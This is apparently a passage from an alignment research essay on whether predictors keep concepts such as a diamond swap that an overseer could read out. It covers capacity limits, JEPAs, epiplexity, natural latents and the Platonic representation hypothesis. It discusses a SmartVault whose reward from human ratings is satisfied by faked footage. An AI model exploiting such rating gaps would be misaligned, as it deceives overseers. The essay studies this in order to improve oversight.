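In principle, an optimal predictor must keep any fact that has some chance of affecting a future observation. A single possible visit from the appraiser is therefore enough to separate the two causal states, even though forgetting the swap adds very little to the prediction loss. A finite network can't keep every such fact. Suppose it has room for one more, and a coin toss at the start of each episode decides the colour of a lamp that comes on later. Remembering the toss reduces the prediction loss by 1 bit per episode, almost 9,000 times as much as remembering the swap.

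The data also contain very few examples to learn from. A million episodes would include about 10,000 tests, of which around ten would reveal a fake. Remembering swaps would save about 114 bits in total, roughly what seven 16-bit parameters can store. If a learner were penalized for each bit of its own description, a special rule for swapped diamonds would be worth having only if it took fewer than 114 bits to describe. Gradient descent doesn't apply this penalty, but the comparison shows how weak the incentive to learn the rule is.

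The prediction error from ignoring whether the diamond has been swapped depends only on how often swaps occur and how often something reveals them, not on the diamond's value. A predictor with limited capacity therefore gains little accuracy by keeping track of a fact that is rare or rarely tested, however much it matters to people.

But the network may not need a separate rule for the swap. Videos contain many objects that people hide, exchange and later reveal, and a network that has learned to keep track of cups and playing cards might track the diamond in the same way, with little added to the network. The calculation shows only that the appraiser's visits add little incentive to do so. The rest of the data may add more.

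### Details that trained systems lost or kept

Experiments in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, show how strongly the training objective affects what a limited model keeps. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that an agent with limited capacity should model only what it needs for planning. Many planning methods estimate the value of a situation *s* from the next reward *r* and the value *v* of the situation *S*′ that follows:

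new value of *s* = average of [*r* + *γ* *v*(*S*′)]

The factor *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of value functions and rules for choosing actions, if this calculation always gives the same result with both. They may differ in every other way. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) also says that these models can leave out whatever is unrelated to the task.

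The more calculations a model has to get right, the less freedom it has. An environment with 10 situations and 2 actions has 180 independent transition probabilities. Grimm and colleagues' bound allows up to 100 of these probabilities to remain free in a model that gives the right results for 2 rules for choosing actions and 5 value functions, all suitably different from one another. With 10 value functions, none remain free and the model must match the environment exactly. Grimm and colleagues also proved that, among models too simple to be exact, the one that predicts best may be wrong for planning even when another would be right.

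A value-equivalent model, which keeps only what is needed to plan for reward, can also omit whether the diamond is really there if the SmartVault's reward comes from people's ratings of footage. Perfectly faked footage would change neither the reward nor any later value.

Small details can also disappear when a system compresses its input. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) compared two systems that trained agents to play Atari games inside a learned world model. IRIS first converted each image into a set of discrete codes, while DIAMOND generated images directly. In the game *Asterix*, IRIS's predictions showed an enemy turning into a reward, then back into an enemy, then into a reward again. These changes involved only a few pixels, but they matter because the agent should avoid enemies and pursue rewards.

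After the equivalent of two hours' play, IRIS scored 854 on *Asterix* and DIAMOND scored 3,699. On *Road Runner*, where IRIS drew the small rewards on the road inconsistently, it scored 9,615 and DIAMOND scored 20,673. The agents were similar, so the paper attributes such improvements mainly to the world model. However, IRIS scored far higher on *Battle Zone*, so better pictures did not help in every game.

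A larger version of DIAMOND, trained on 87 hours of the shooting game *Counter-Strike*, also lost information. When a player walked up to a wall, the model could lose the surroundings and generate a different weapon or part of the map. It also let players jump again in mid-air, which the real game never allows. Players seldom tried this in the recordings, so the data contained little evidence of the rule against it, as with the fake diamond.

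A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) uses an encoder to summarise each observation, then predicts the next summary from the current one instead of predicting the next image. Training shapes the summaries as well as the predictions, so the system can make its task easier by summarising predictable features.

In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), Sobal and colleagues trained JEPAs on videos of a dot moving across a noisy background, then tried to read the dot's position from the models' representations. This worked when the noise changed in every frame but failed when it stayed fixed throughout each video. A system trained to reconstruct the pixels of the fixed-noise videos still represented the dot at all but the highest noise levels. A JEPA can make perfect predictions on these videos by copying the background and ignoring everything that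 moves. They suggested that a JEPA trained on dash-cam footage might similarly learn about clouds instead of traffic.

Newer systems have shown similar behaviour. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) describes a result from Karmann and colleagues in which a JEPA trained on the game *Pong* encoded the slowly changing score but suppressed the ball. In a 2026 experiment by Pendharkar, a visual cue determined which action would earn a reward, but a probe could barely detect the cue in the summary. The cue changed at random and did not help predict anything else in the images, and the training objective did not include the reward.

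Levy and colleagues argue that "slow" and "predictable" are incomplete explanations, because an unpredictable feature can help to predict others. Suppose a traffic light turns red or green at random every second, and a cyclist rides in the next second exactly when the light is green. A 2-bit summary that holds the light and the cyclist gives 1 bit of information about the summary's next value, whereas one that holds the cyclist and a randomly flickering pixel gives none. The light is therefore worth keeping even though it is unpredictable.

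In their theory, training selects the set of features that carries the most information about its own future, among the sets that fill the available space. Two unchanging details of the background would carry 2 bits, so they would displace both the light and the cyclist. In experiments with summaries too small to hold everything, a random feature did become easier to read from the summary as it became more useful for predicting other features. Strengthening the links within one group of features could also push out an unrelated group whose own links had not changed, so whether a concept is kept can depend on what else is in the scene.

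These systems would treat the fake diamond differently depending on whether it looked different from the real one. A permanent scratch on the fake can be predicted perfectly from earlier frames that show it, so it is the sort of feature a JEPA tends to keep. If the two diamonds look the same, an encoder that summarises only the last few frames has no evidence of the swap to keep once the thief is out of those frames.

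### Networks that keep more than they need

The minimal predictor is therefore a poor guide to what a large network has discarded. Training rewards accuracy, and a network with spare capacity loses no accuracy by keeping information it doesn't need.

Transformers in particular are under little pressure to discard information. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer's memory grows with the length of its input. Each prediction can draw directly on the stored activations from earlier positions, so nothing forces the network to compress the past into a summary. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof that a language model's state almost surely identifies the whole text is another reason to expect surplus information. Riechers and colleagues recovered compact states from networks' activations, but this doesn't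 show that the networks had discarded the rest, because a linear map can find those states whatever else the activations contain.

For the SmartVault, this suggests looking at the activations from the time of the theft. To predict how the thief's hands would move, the predictor probably had to represent something like "he is exchanging the stones". If it is a transformer, those activations stay in memory as long as the footage remains in its context, the stretch of input it can use. An overseer might find the swap there even if the activations for the latest frame contain no information about it.

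However, surplus information may be hard to use. If a network has stored only the pixels of the theft, the overseer's probe has to infer what happened from them. Because no later forecast depends on the answer, training does not reward the network for inferring it afterwards or keeping it in a convenient form.

Engineers also have reasons to make memories more compact. Teoh and colleagues train a transformer to predict its next hidden state (the output of its final layer) from the current one and the next word or word fragment. They prove that if this training succeeds completely, each hidden state contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. In their tests, the method improved planning and made text generation up to 3.3 times faster.

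Their theorem guarantees that the hidden state is sufficient but not that it is minimal, so a network trained this way could still retain information about the swap. It would have to carry that information from each state to the next in a vector of fixed size, which would leave less room for information that improves the forecasts. The same tradeoff applies to a transformer once the theft is no longer in its context.

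## How limited computing power favours high-level concepts

Even a transformer with room to store every observation has a limited amount of computation for each prediction. The theory of causal states leaves out this limit, since it describes what an ideal predictor would remember but not how long it would take to compute a forecast. Sober's predictor, which gains nothing from a concept of money because it can track every particle, also has unlimited computing power. A predictor that can't track every particle needs a way to forecast payments with less computation, and high-level concepts often provide one.

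### Gliders

The standard illustration is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. An early account, *The Game of Life, Part I* (Gardner, 1970), already used names for larger patterns on the grid, such as the "glider", which moves, and the "gun", which repeatedly shoots out moving objects. A glider consists of five live cells. Every four steps it returns to its original shape, one cell further along a diagonal.

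Suppose we want to know where a glider will be after 1,000 steps on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. A program that applies the rule to every cell makes a billion updates, and one that skips the empty areas still makes about 25,000. Someone who recognises the glider only has to move it 250 cells along the diagonal. With several gliders, they also have to check whether any paths cross, and know what each kind of collision leaves behind.

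The shortcut saves computation but requires more knowledge. The rule of the Game of Life fits into three sentences, while a catalogue of its moving objects and their collisions could fill a book. A predictor can therefore use a short program that runs slowly or a longer one that runs quickly.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed that a pattern is real if people could use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. For example, listing every dot in a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If nearly all the dots fit a pattern of five black bars, it is shorter to describe the bars and list the exceptions, at about 10 bits each. Dennett counted the objects in the Game of Life as real patterns for the same reason. But his test measures only the length of a description, not the time needed to use it. If a game starts from a random grid, the starting grid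 and the rule describe the whole game about as briefly as possible without mentioning gliders, but gliders become useful when there isn't time to run the rule.

Some systems' states can be predicted from their parts, but only by simulating every step in between. *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, by Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes, describes this as the philosopher Mark Bedau's idea of weak emergence. In Conway's Game of Life, live cells can be arranged into a working computer, so no shortcut can predict the future state of every grid.

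A predictor also doesn't need the concept of a glider if it only has to forecast the next step. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) reports that LifeGPT, a transformer trained on 10,000 random grids, predicted the next grid perfectly in 109 of 110 tests. A network may even follow the cells for a few steps. *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination* (2024) trained networks to output a later grid, such as the fourth, and used a decoder to turn their hidden layers into pictures. The hidden layers could be highly interpretable, which is consistent with the networks computing the grids in between. However, training doesn't always find a short program, even when one exists. *The Geometry of Logic* cites *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020), in which minimal convolutional networks rarely learned even the one-step rule.

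### Structure and apparent randomness

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turned the tradeoff between knowledge and computation into a measurement. They consider every program *P* that assigns probabilities to possible data *X* and finishes within a time limit *T*. Each program has a cost in bits, which is its own length plus the average surprise of the data under its probabilities:

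cost of *P* = |*P*| + average of log<sub>2</sub>(1/*P*(*X*))

Let *P*\* be the program with the lowest cost. Its two parts measure different things:

epiplexity: *S*<sub>*T*</sub>(*X*) = |*P*\*|

time-bounded entropy: *H*<sub>*T*</sub>(*X*) = average of log<sub>2</sub>(1/*P*\*(*X*))

Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a learner can extract from data within a given computing time. Time-bounded entropy is the amount of information in the data that still looks random to that learner. A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity and a million bits of time-bounded entropy. A million alternating 0s and 1s have very little of either.

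How random a dataset looks can depend heavily on the learner's time limit. Suppose a cryptographic pseudorandom generator stretches a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits. A program with unlimited time could try all 2<sup>128</sup> seeds, so for it the data would contain only 128 bits of randomness. To any learner with a realistic time limit, the same data look like a million coin tosses with nothing to learn. Finzi and colleagues proved a general version of this result.

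Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The quick method measures the area between the curve of prediction loss during training and its final level. If the loss keeps falling for a long time, the network has absorbed a lot of information. A slower and more rigorous method counts the bits needed to guide a second network as it learns to imitate the first. The quick estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order by how much structure they have. Neither method shows what the structure is. A clean concept of a glider and a jumble of special cases would count equally if they took the same number of bits.

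### Three rules with different results

An elementary cellular automaton is a simpler relative of Life. It has a single row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits specify each of the 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to read a row of 64 cells and output the row 48 steps later, then estimated epiplexity and entropy for 100 million tokens of output.

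Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, and the row has moved 48 places to the right. The networks learned this quickly, and the data had little epiplexity or entropy.

Under rule 30, which is chaotic, the loss did not improve. The entropy was as high as possible and the epiplexity was close to zero. Yet the output is deterministic, and an ordinary program can compute it exactly with 3,072 cell updates, which takes a laptop a tiny fraction of a second. In another experiment, transformers learned to predict the same rule 8 steps ahead about as well as possible. The networks in the 48-step experiment had at most nine layers, too few to follow the rule one step at a time, and they apparently found no shortcut.

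Rule 54 produces gliders that move along the row and collide. The loss fell slowly as training continued, and the data had moderate entropy and high epiplexity. The networks were learning something that made the outcome partly predictable, although the rule is no longer than the other two. Limited computing power therefore favours learning high-level concepts only when the system has regularities that a predictor can use with less computation than it would need to run the rule.

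### When simulation becomes affordable

A predictor with more computing power may not need the shortcuts. Finzi and colleagues use this to define emergence. Let Φ be the rule for one step, Φ<sup>*k*</sup> the result of applying it *k* times, and *T*<sub>2</sub> a much larger time limit than *T*<sub>1</sub>. The system is "epiplexity-emergent" if, as the grid grows and *k* is chosen to suit its size:

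*S*<sub>*T*1</sub>(Φ(*X*) | *X*) − *S*<sub>*T*2</sub>(Φ(*X*) | *X*) stays bounded

*S*<sub>*T*1</sub>(Φ<sup>*k*</sup>(*X*) | *X*) − *S*<sub>*T*2</sub>(Φ<sup>*k*</sup>(*X*) | *X*) grows without limit

Both learners can predict one step with the same short program. Over many steps, the faster learner can keep running that program, while the slower one has to learn more and more about the objects that appear. Finzi and colleagues expect this to happen in the Game of Life, because larger grids contain more kinds of objects worth knowing about. They haven't proved it, and they think a proof would be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the objects.

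They tested the idea on rule 54, this time over 64 steps. A direct model had to output the final row immediately. A looped model first output intermediate rows at regular intervals, using each to help predict the next. These extra rows counted towards both its computing budget and its total number of bits.

The direct model was better on small computing budgets. As the budget grew, its predictions improved and its epiplexity rose, which Finzi and colleagues attribute to learning more kinds of glider and more of their collisions. Above a certain budget, a looped model with 16 stages became the better choice, and both the lowest achievable cost and the epiplexity fell abruptly. They write that the looped model had probably learned the simple rule and was applying it repeatedly, which it probably lacked the computing power to do below that budget.

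Looped models with 2, 4 or 8 stages had no advantage over the direct model. Finzi and colleagues suggest that each stage still covered too many steps. With 16 stages, each stage covers four steps, and a cell's value after four steps depends on only nine cells, which have 512 possible combinations. With 8 stages, each stage covers eight steps, and the value depends on 17 cells, which have 131,072 possible combinations.

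This is evidence that additional computing power can remove the need for high-level concepts. Chess is a more familiar example. The network in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play at a superhuman level, has tens of millions of parameters. With unlimited time, a much shorter program could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end, without using ideas such as controlling the centre of the board.

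But nobody looked inside the rule 54 models for gliders. The claim that the direct model learned about them is inferred from the number of bits it absorbed, and those bits could have encoded a mix of partial regularities instead, much like the messy mismatch that worries Christiano and colleagues. The evidence about the looped model is somewhat better, because a short program can't hold a long list of objects. Even so, nobody observed a network losing a concept. Epiplexity dropped because a different type of model became the best one for the compute budget.

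The looped model's training data also included the correct row after every fourth step, so the model didn't have to infer the intermediate states from the final ones. Nobody could provide the equivalent data for the SmartVault's predictor, which would be the positions of the atoms between one frame of video and the next.

An overseer would not have lost much in this case either, because the looped model outputs every cell at every fourth step, and a simple search through those rows would find the gliders.

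Finzi and colleagues consider it unusual for a predictor to be able to find such a simple solution. For natural data and realistic budgets, they expect more computing power to reveal more structure. Based on published results for language models, they estimate that epiplexity grows as roughly the 0.19 power of the computing budget when the budget is small relative to the amount of data. Ten times as much computing would extract about 1.5 times as much structure. This is weak evidence against a sudden drop, because the formula relies on the assumption that models improve smoothly.

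### Simulating a room atom by atom

A predictor at the far end of this process would simulate everything at the lowest level. Christiano and colleagues use a test case in which a predictor models the world in terms of low-level physics and humans want to know how many people are in a room. Such a predictor's program could be short, since every atom obeys the same laws, but it would have an enormous number of variables.

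They also work through a version in which the whole world is a Game of Life. People in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They explain the changing numbers with objects, such as a "glider", which has five live cells and moves diagonally. The predictor has no such objects. It starts with every possible history of the cells, discards those that contradict the observed numbers, and forecasts from the rest. To find the probability that a glider is at a certain place, a translator adds up the probabilities of the histories in which the glider's pattern of cells appears there. For larger objects, it has to store larger patterns.

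The example shows exactly what translation would mean, but no computer could run this predictor, because one block alone has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible arrangements. Christiano and colleagues say the low-level physics example isn't particularly realistic either, which fits their view that a mismatch between atoms and solid bodies is unlikely.

Rough arithmetic suggests that a model could not predict the behaviour of even a small object by simulating its atoms. A one-carat diamond contains about 10<sup>22</sup> atoms, and simulations of moving atoms typically advance by about a millionth of a nanosecond per step. Even at one operation per atom per step, which is far too few, simulating one second of the diamond would take 10<sup>37</sup> operations. According to Finzi and colleagues, training Llama 3 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, took about 10<sup>25</sup>. The simulation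 would therefore need a trillion times as much computing as the training run. A training run a thousand times larger would still fall short by a factor of a billion, and a model can use only a tiny fraction of its training computation on any one prediction.

Even with faster computers, the predictor would need to know where the atoms are. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz system, a set of three equations in which small errors grow exponentially. The model had to predict the state so far ahead that an initial error would have grown about ten-trillion-fold. It did no better than a model that hadn't seen the starting point, but it did learn the butterfly-shaped region where the system spends its time. When measurements limit prediction, general knowledge like this remains useful however much computing power is available.

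Working out the hidden details also takes a lot of computing. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues hid up to five of the 32 starting cells from networks that had to predict four steps of rule 30. The computing needed to reach the best possible loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the networks were trying every combination. Far more is hidden in a real room, where a camera records almost nothing about the atoms.

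Christiano and colleagues point out in a footnote that a low-level predictor would still have to estimate which starting arrangements of atoms are likely. It would have to give a high probability to arrangements that form people, and doing that well would require all its information about human psychology. The predictor would therefore have to contain some high-level knowledge, though perhaps not as separate variables.

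Coarser simulations need much less computation. A room of 50 cubic metres contains 50 billion cubes one millimetre across. Simulating one second of footage, with 1,000 updates per cube and 100 operations per update, would take about as much computation as generating 36,000 tokens with a model the size of Llama 3 70B. The diamond would fill around 57 cubes, and a short program could find it by searching the grid.

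A predictor like this couldn't forecast what the owner will say when she sees an empty stand. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, so a simulation this coarse would leave out nearly everything that determines her words. To predict people with any realistic amount of computing power, a network needs shortcuts at a much higher level, which is also the level of concepts such as consent. But its shortcuts needn't be the ones people use. Dennett observed that creatures with different senses or interests might readily see patterns that are invisible to us. A network trained on different data and with different computing power could likewise categorise human behaviour differently from us.

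## Whether different learners converge on the same concepts

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, minds of very different kinds will mostly settle on the same shortcuts. Wentworth's statement of the hypothesis, which appears in LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, an entry on an online forum about reasoning and AI, has two parts:

1. The physical world abstracts well. For most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system, and the short summaries that hold this information are the concepts people typically use.
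2. A wide variety of minds will learn to use approximately the same summaries.

The first part claims both that short summaries exist and that they are human concepts. Gases support the claim that short summaries exist, because a gas's energy and volume still matter long after its molecules have scattered. But some lasting summaries are not human concepts. In the ring of cells, for example, whether the number of 1s is odd or even never changes, but hardly anyone watching would think of that property.

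*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) offers informal evidence that different learners converge on the same concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have found most of the candidate meanings before they heard it. Engineers can also merge different language models into one that works. But both cases involve similar learners, since babies have the same kind of brain and senses, and the merged models are usually retrained copies of one original.

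### A variable that another agent can't avoid

Wentworth and Lorell also proved a theorem about when two agents' concepts must correspond. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model that assigns probabilities to two observations, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, such as two patches of a photograph of a bicycle. The models make the same predictions, but Alice's explains the observations with a latent variable Λ<sub>A</sub> and Bob's with a different one, Λ<sub>B</sub>. The theorem uses two conditions.

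*Mediation* means that the latent explains everything the two observations have in common:

*P*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub> | Λ) *P*(*X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ)

For example, a run of sixes suggests that a die is loaded and will therefore roll more sixes. But someone who already knows exactly how the die is loaded learns nothing about later rolls from the run. The die's bias therefore mediates between earlier and later rolls.

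*Redundancy* means that either observation alone is enough to work out the latent:

*H*(Λ | *X*<sub>1</sub>) = *H*(Λ | *X*<sub>2</sub>) = 0

The bicycle's colour is redundant if both patches show it. It may not mediate between the patches, because they could also share lighting or scratched paint.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate. They prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is also redundant.

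To see why redundancy is enough, suppose Alice can calculate her latent from *X*<sub>1</sub> alone or from *X*<sub>2</sub> alone. Once we fix the value of Bob's latent, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are independent, so Alice's two results are independent too. But her two results are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Each value of Bob's latent therefore allows only one value of Alice's.

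Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob might use *X*<sub>1</sub> as his latent. This is a mediator, since someone who knows *X*<sub>1</sub> can't learn anything more about *X*<sub>2</sub> by looking at *X*<sub>1</sub> again. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if *X*<sub>1</sub> alone determines it. Bob might equally use *X*<sub>2</sub>, so *X*<sub>2</sub> alone must also determine Alice's latent.

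The argument that redundancy is enough doesn't assume that Alice's latent mediates. If Alice is an overseer and Bob is a predictor, she only has to be able to work out her concept from each observation, and the concept doesn't have to explain everything the observations have in common.

The theorem also has an approximate version:

*H*(Λ<sub>A</sub> | Λ<sub>B</sub>) ≤ *ε*<sub>med</sub> + 2*ε*<sub>red</sub>

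Here *ε*<sub>med</sub> measures how far Bob's latent is from making the observations independent, and *ε*<sub>red</sub> is the most uncertainty that either observation alone leaves about Alice's latent.

Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same median. The two may well differ only if the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so this applies to roughly 6% of the possible biases.

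On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. By the theorem, the bias therefore leaves at most 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about this median. Counting the two errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the theorem's bound holds but is somewhat loose.

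### Applying the theorem to the vault

For a predictor, let *X*<sub>1</sub> be everything it has observed and *X*<sub>2</sub> everything it will observe. If a state forecasts *X*<sub>2</sub> as well as the whole history does, the past and future are independent given that state, so it mediates between them. By the theorem, the state must determine any fact that *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> would each be enough to establish. For example, if today's footage and tomorrow's jeweller's report would each show whether the diamond is there, an ideal predictor's state must contain that information.

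A secret swap fails this test, because no later footage reveals it, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

The approximate version is also weak for rare events. Even when Bob's latent mediates perfectly, the bound is informative only if the two observations leave little uncertainty about the fact compared with the total. If both leave the same amount, each must remove more than half of the total. When only one stone in 1,000 is a fake, the total uncertainty is 0.0114 bits. If a network's state falls short of perfect mediation by 0.02 bits, the error would usually count as small, but it is more than the total, so the bound would still hold even if the state contained no information about swaps.

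Consent is an intermediate case. Let *X*<sub>1</sub> be a conversation that settles whether a patient agreed to an operation, and *X*<sub>2</sub> the patient's behaviour over the following year. Suppose half of the patients agreed, and the best guess about consent from later behaviour always has a 10% chance of being wrong. The redundancy error is then about 0.47 bits. A latent that fully explains how the conversation relates to the behaviour must therefore remove at least half of the uncertainty about consent, but this guarantee is too weak for judging individual cases.

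Even where the theorem applies exactly, the function from Bob's latent to Alice's may be too complicated for anyone to find. Suppose Alice's natural latent is a temperature and Bob stores the same number in encrypted form. His version is also a natural latent, because the definition depends only on the information a variable contains. Bob's latent might also be every pixel of one observation, with no separate encoding of the temperature. The theorem therefore guarantees that Bob's latent contains information about the concept, but not that the information is usable or separately encoded, or that the network uses it.

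Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide the data. "Dog" may be redundant across successive seconds of video, since each second shows the animal, but it isn't redundant across the dog's atoms, since no single atom is enough to distinguish a dog from a cat. Similarly, 500 rolls of a die give a good estimate of how it is loaded, while one roll gives little information. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on some division into observations, and that each agent's latent explains how those observations are related. A network that models how one frame leads to the next might have no variable that explains how the left half of a frame relates to the right.

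Exact natural latents are rare. They exist only when some quantity calculated from *X*<sub>1</sub> always equals a quantity calculated from *X*<sub>2</sub>, and the observations are otherwise independent. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* gives the example of a fair coin toss and a copy of its result. If the copy is perfect, the shared bit can be read from either one. If there is a 1% chance that a fresh toss replaces the copy, the mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955, but no nontrivial quantity can be calculated with certainty from each one separately. The original toss is still an approximate natural latent, with an error of about 0.045 bits, so in practice the theory has to rely on approximations.

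The approximate theorem still requires the agents to make exactly the same predictions about the two observations. According to *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, small differences in what two agents predict can sometimes make translation fail badly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* discusses possible repairs, such as assuming that the environment has a single true distribution and that both agents look for latents that are approximately natural under it.

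This problem matters for oversight because people want help from predictors that forecast better than they do. The theorem can still apply to parts of the world that people and the predictor forecast equally well. But when a plan is too complicated for people to follow, their forecasts will usually differ from the predictor's, which is when an overseer most needs a guarantee.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, also addresses when agents will have the same concepts. According to *Elementary Condensation*, the theory concludes roughly that there is a right answer to what the concepts in a dataset are, and that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on it. Like Wentworth and Lorell, Eisenstat starts from agreement on a few variables, which *Condensation and Relevance* compares to the readings of scientific instruments. If a swap has no effect on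 those readings, neither theory gives a reason to expect both agents to represent it.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers have also looked for convergence directly by comparing trained networks. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of something more basic. On this view, a photograph and its caption are both produced by the same event, and large enough models trained on either images or text will learn the statistics of the underlying events.

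An idealised learner shows how this could happen. Suppose that a model learns to treat observations as similar when they tend to occur together. In the version analysed by Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, the similarity it learns between observations *x* and *x*′ is, apart from a constant:

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = *t* log [*P*(*x*′ | *x*) / *P*(*x*′)]

Here *P*(*x*′ | *x*) is the probability of observing *x*′ alongside *x*, *P*(*x*′) is its overall probability, and *t* is a fixed scale. If every event has its own image and its own caption, an ideal image model and an ideal text model will learn the same similarities.

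That condition fails in the SmartVault, where a real diamond and a perfect fake produce the same picture, so the argument for convergence doesn't cover the distinction the owner cares about most.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, describe how Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. Then they found the ten captions that a language model represented as most similar to the image's own caption, and counted how many of the same items appeared on both lists. If *N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) and *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*) are the two lists of *k* neighbours for item *i*, the score is:

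average over *i* of |*N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*)| / *k*

Koepke and colleagues ran this test with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, and OpenLLaMA, a small language model, and got a score of 0.135. This means the two lists shared an average of 1.35 neighbours out of ten, whereas random lists would share about 0.1. Huh and colleagues had found that more capable language models agreed better with vision models.

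### Disputes about the measurements

Four studies in 2026 reached different conclusions about this evidence, partly because they measured similarity in different ways.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that similarity scores can rise with the size of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. One popular measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items. For unrelated representations, its average score grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of items, so wider networks look more alike. Deeper networks also look more alike, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and more layers give more chances of a high score by luck.

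To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that images no longer matched them, then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and took a high percentile of the resulting scores, *τ*, as the level that chance could explain. If *s* is the original score and 1 is the maximum, the corrected score is:

max[(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), 0]

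For example, if a pair of networks scores 0.6 and *τ* is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

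Koepke and colleagues questioned how much even the neighbour overlap shows about convergence. With only 1,024 items, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. With millions of items, they may make different but reasonable choices. For example, a vision model may match a photograph of a car to one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photograph's caption to another caption about the same make of car.

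When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so a larger collection does not inevitably produce such low overlap. The overlap between vision and language models remained stable when they compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. They concluded that vision and language models agree about broad categories but organise the details differently.

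More detailed captions did not make vision and language models agree as closely as two vision models do. Koepke and colleagues used Gemini, Google's AI model, to generate captions of up to 500 words for photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. It reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models on a measure that ranks all the distances between items, and 83–92% on centered kernel alignment (CKA), which mostly reflects the broadest differences.

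Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the newer models no longer followed the trend from 2024, and their agreement with DINOv2 levelled off. The trend partly continued on tests closer to predicting text. These results make it less likely that scaling up language models alone will bring them into full agreement with vision models, although the study did not scale up both kinds together.

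*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons mixed up whether models agree locally or globally with whether they agree on exact distances. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two questions, the paper uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. The measure is based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects every item to every other, directly or through intermediate items. The paper counts the links that two models' trees share.

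The overlap between the trees increased with model capability, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction. This trend weakened when You and colleagues also required the links to match in length, and weakened further as they made the requirement stricter. The same happened with nearest neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on how items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on exact distances.

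Shi and colleagues found a problem with the global part of this conclusion. Every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest way to connect the item to the rest. In the pairs they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared, so comparing the trees still mostly measures local agreement.

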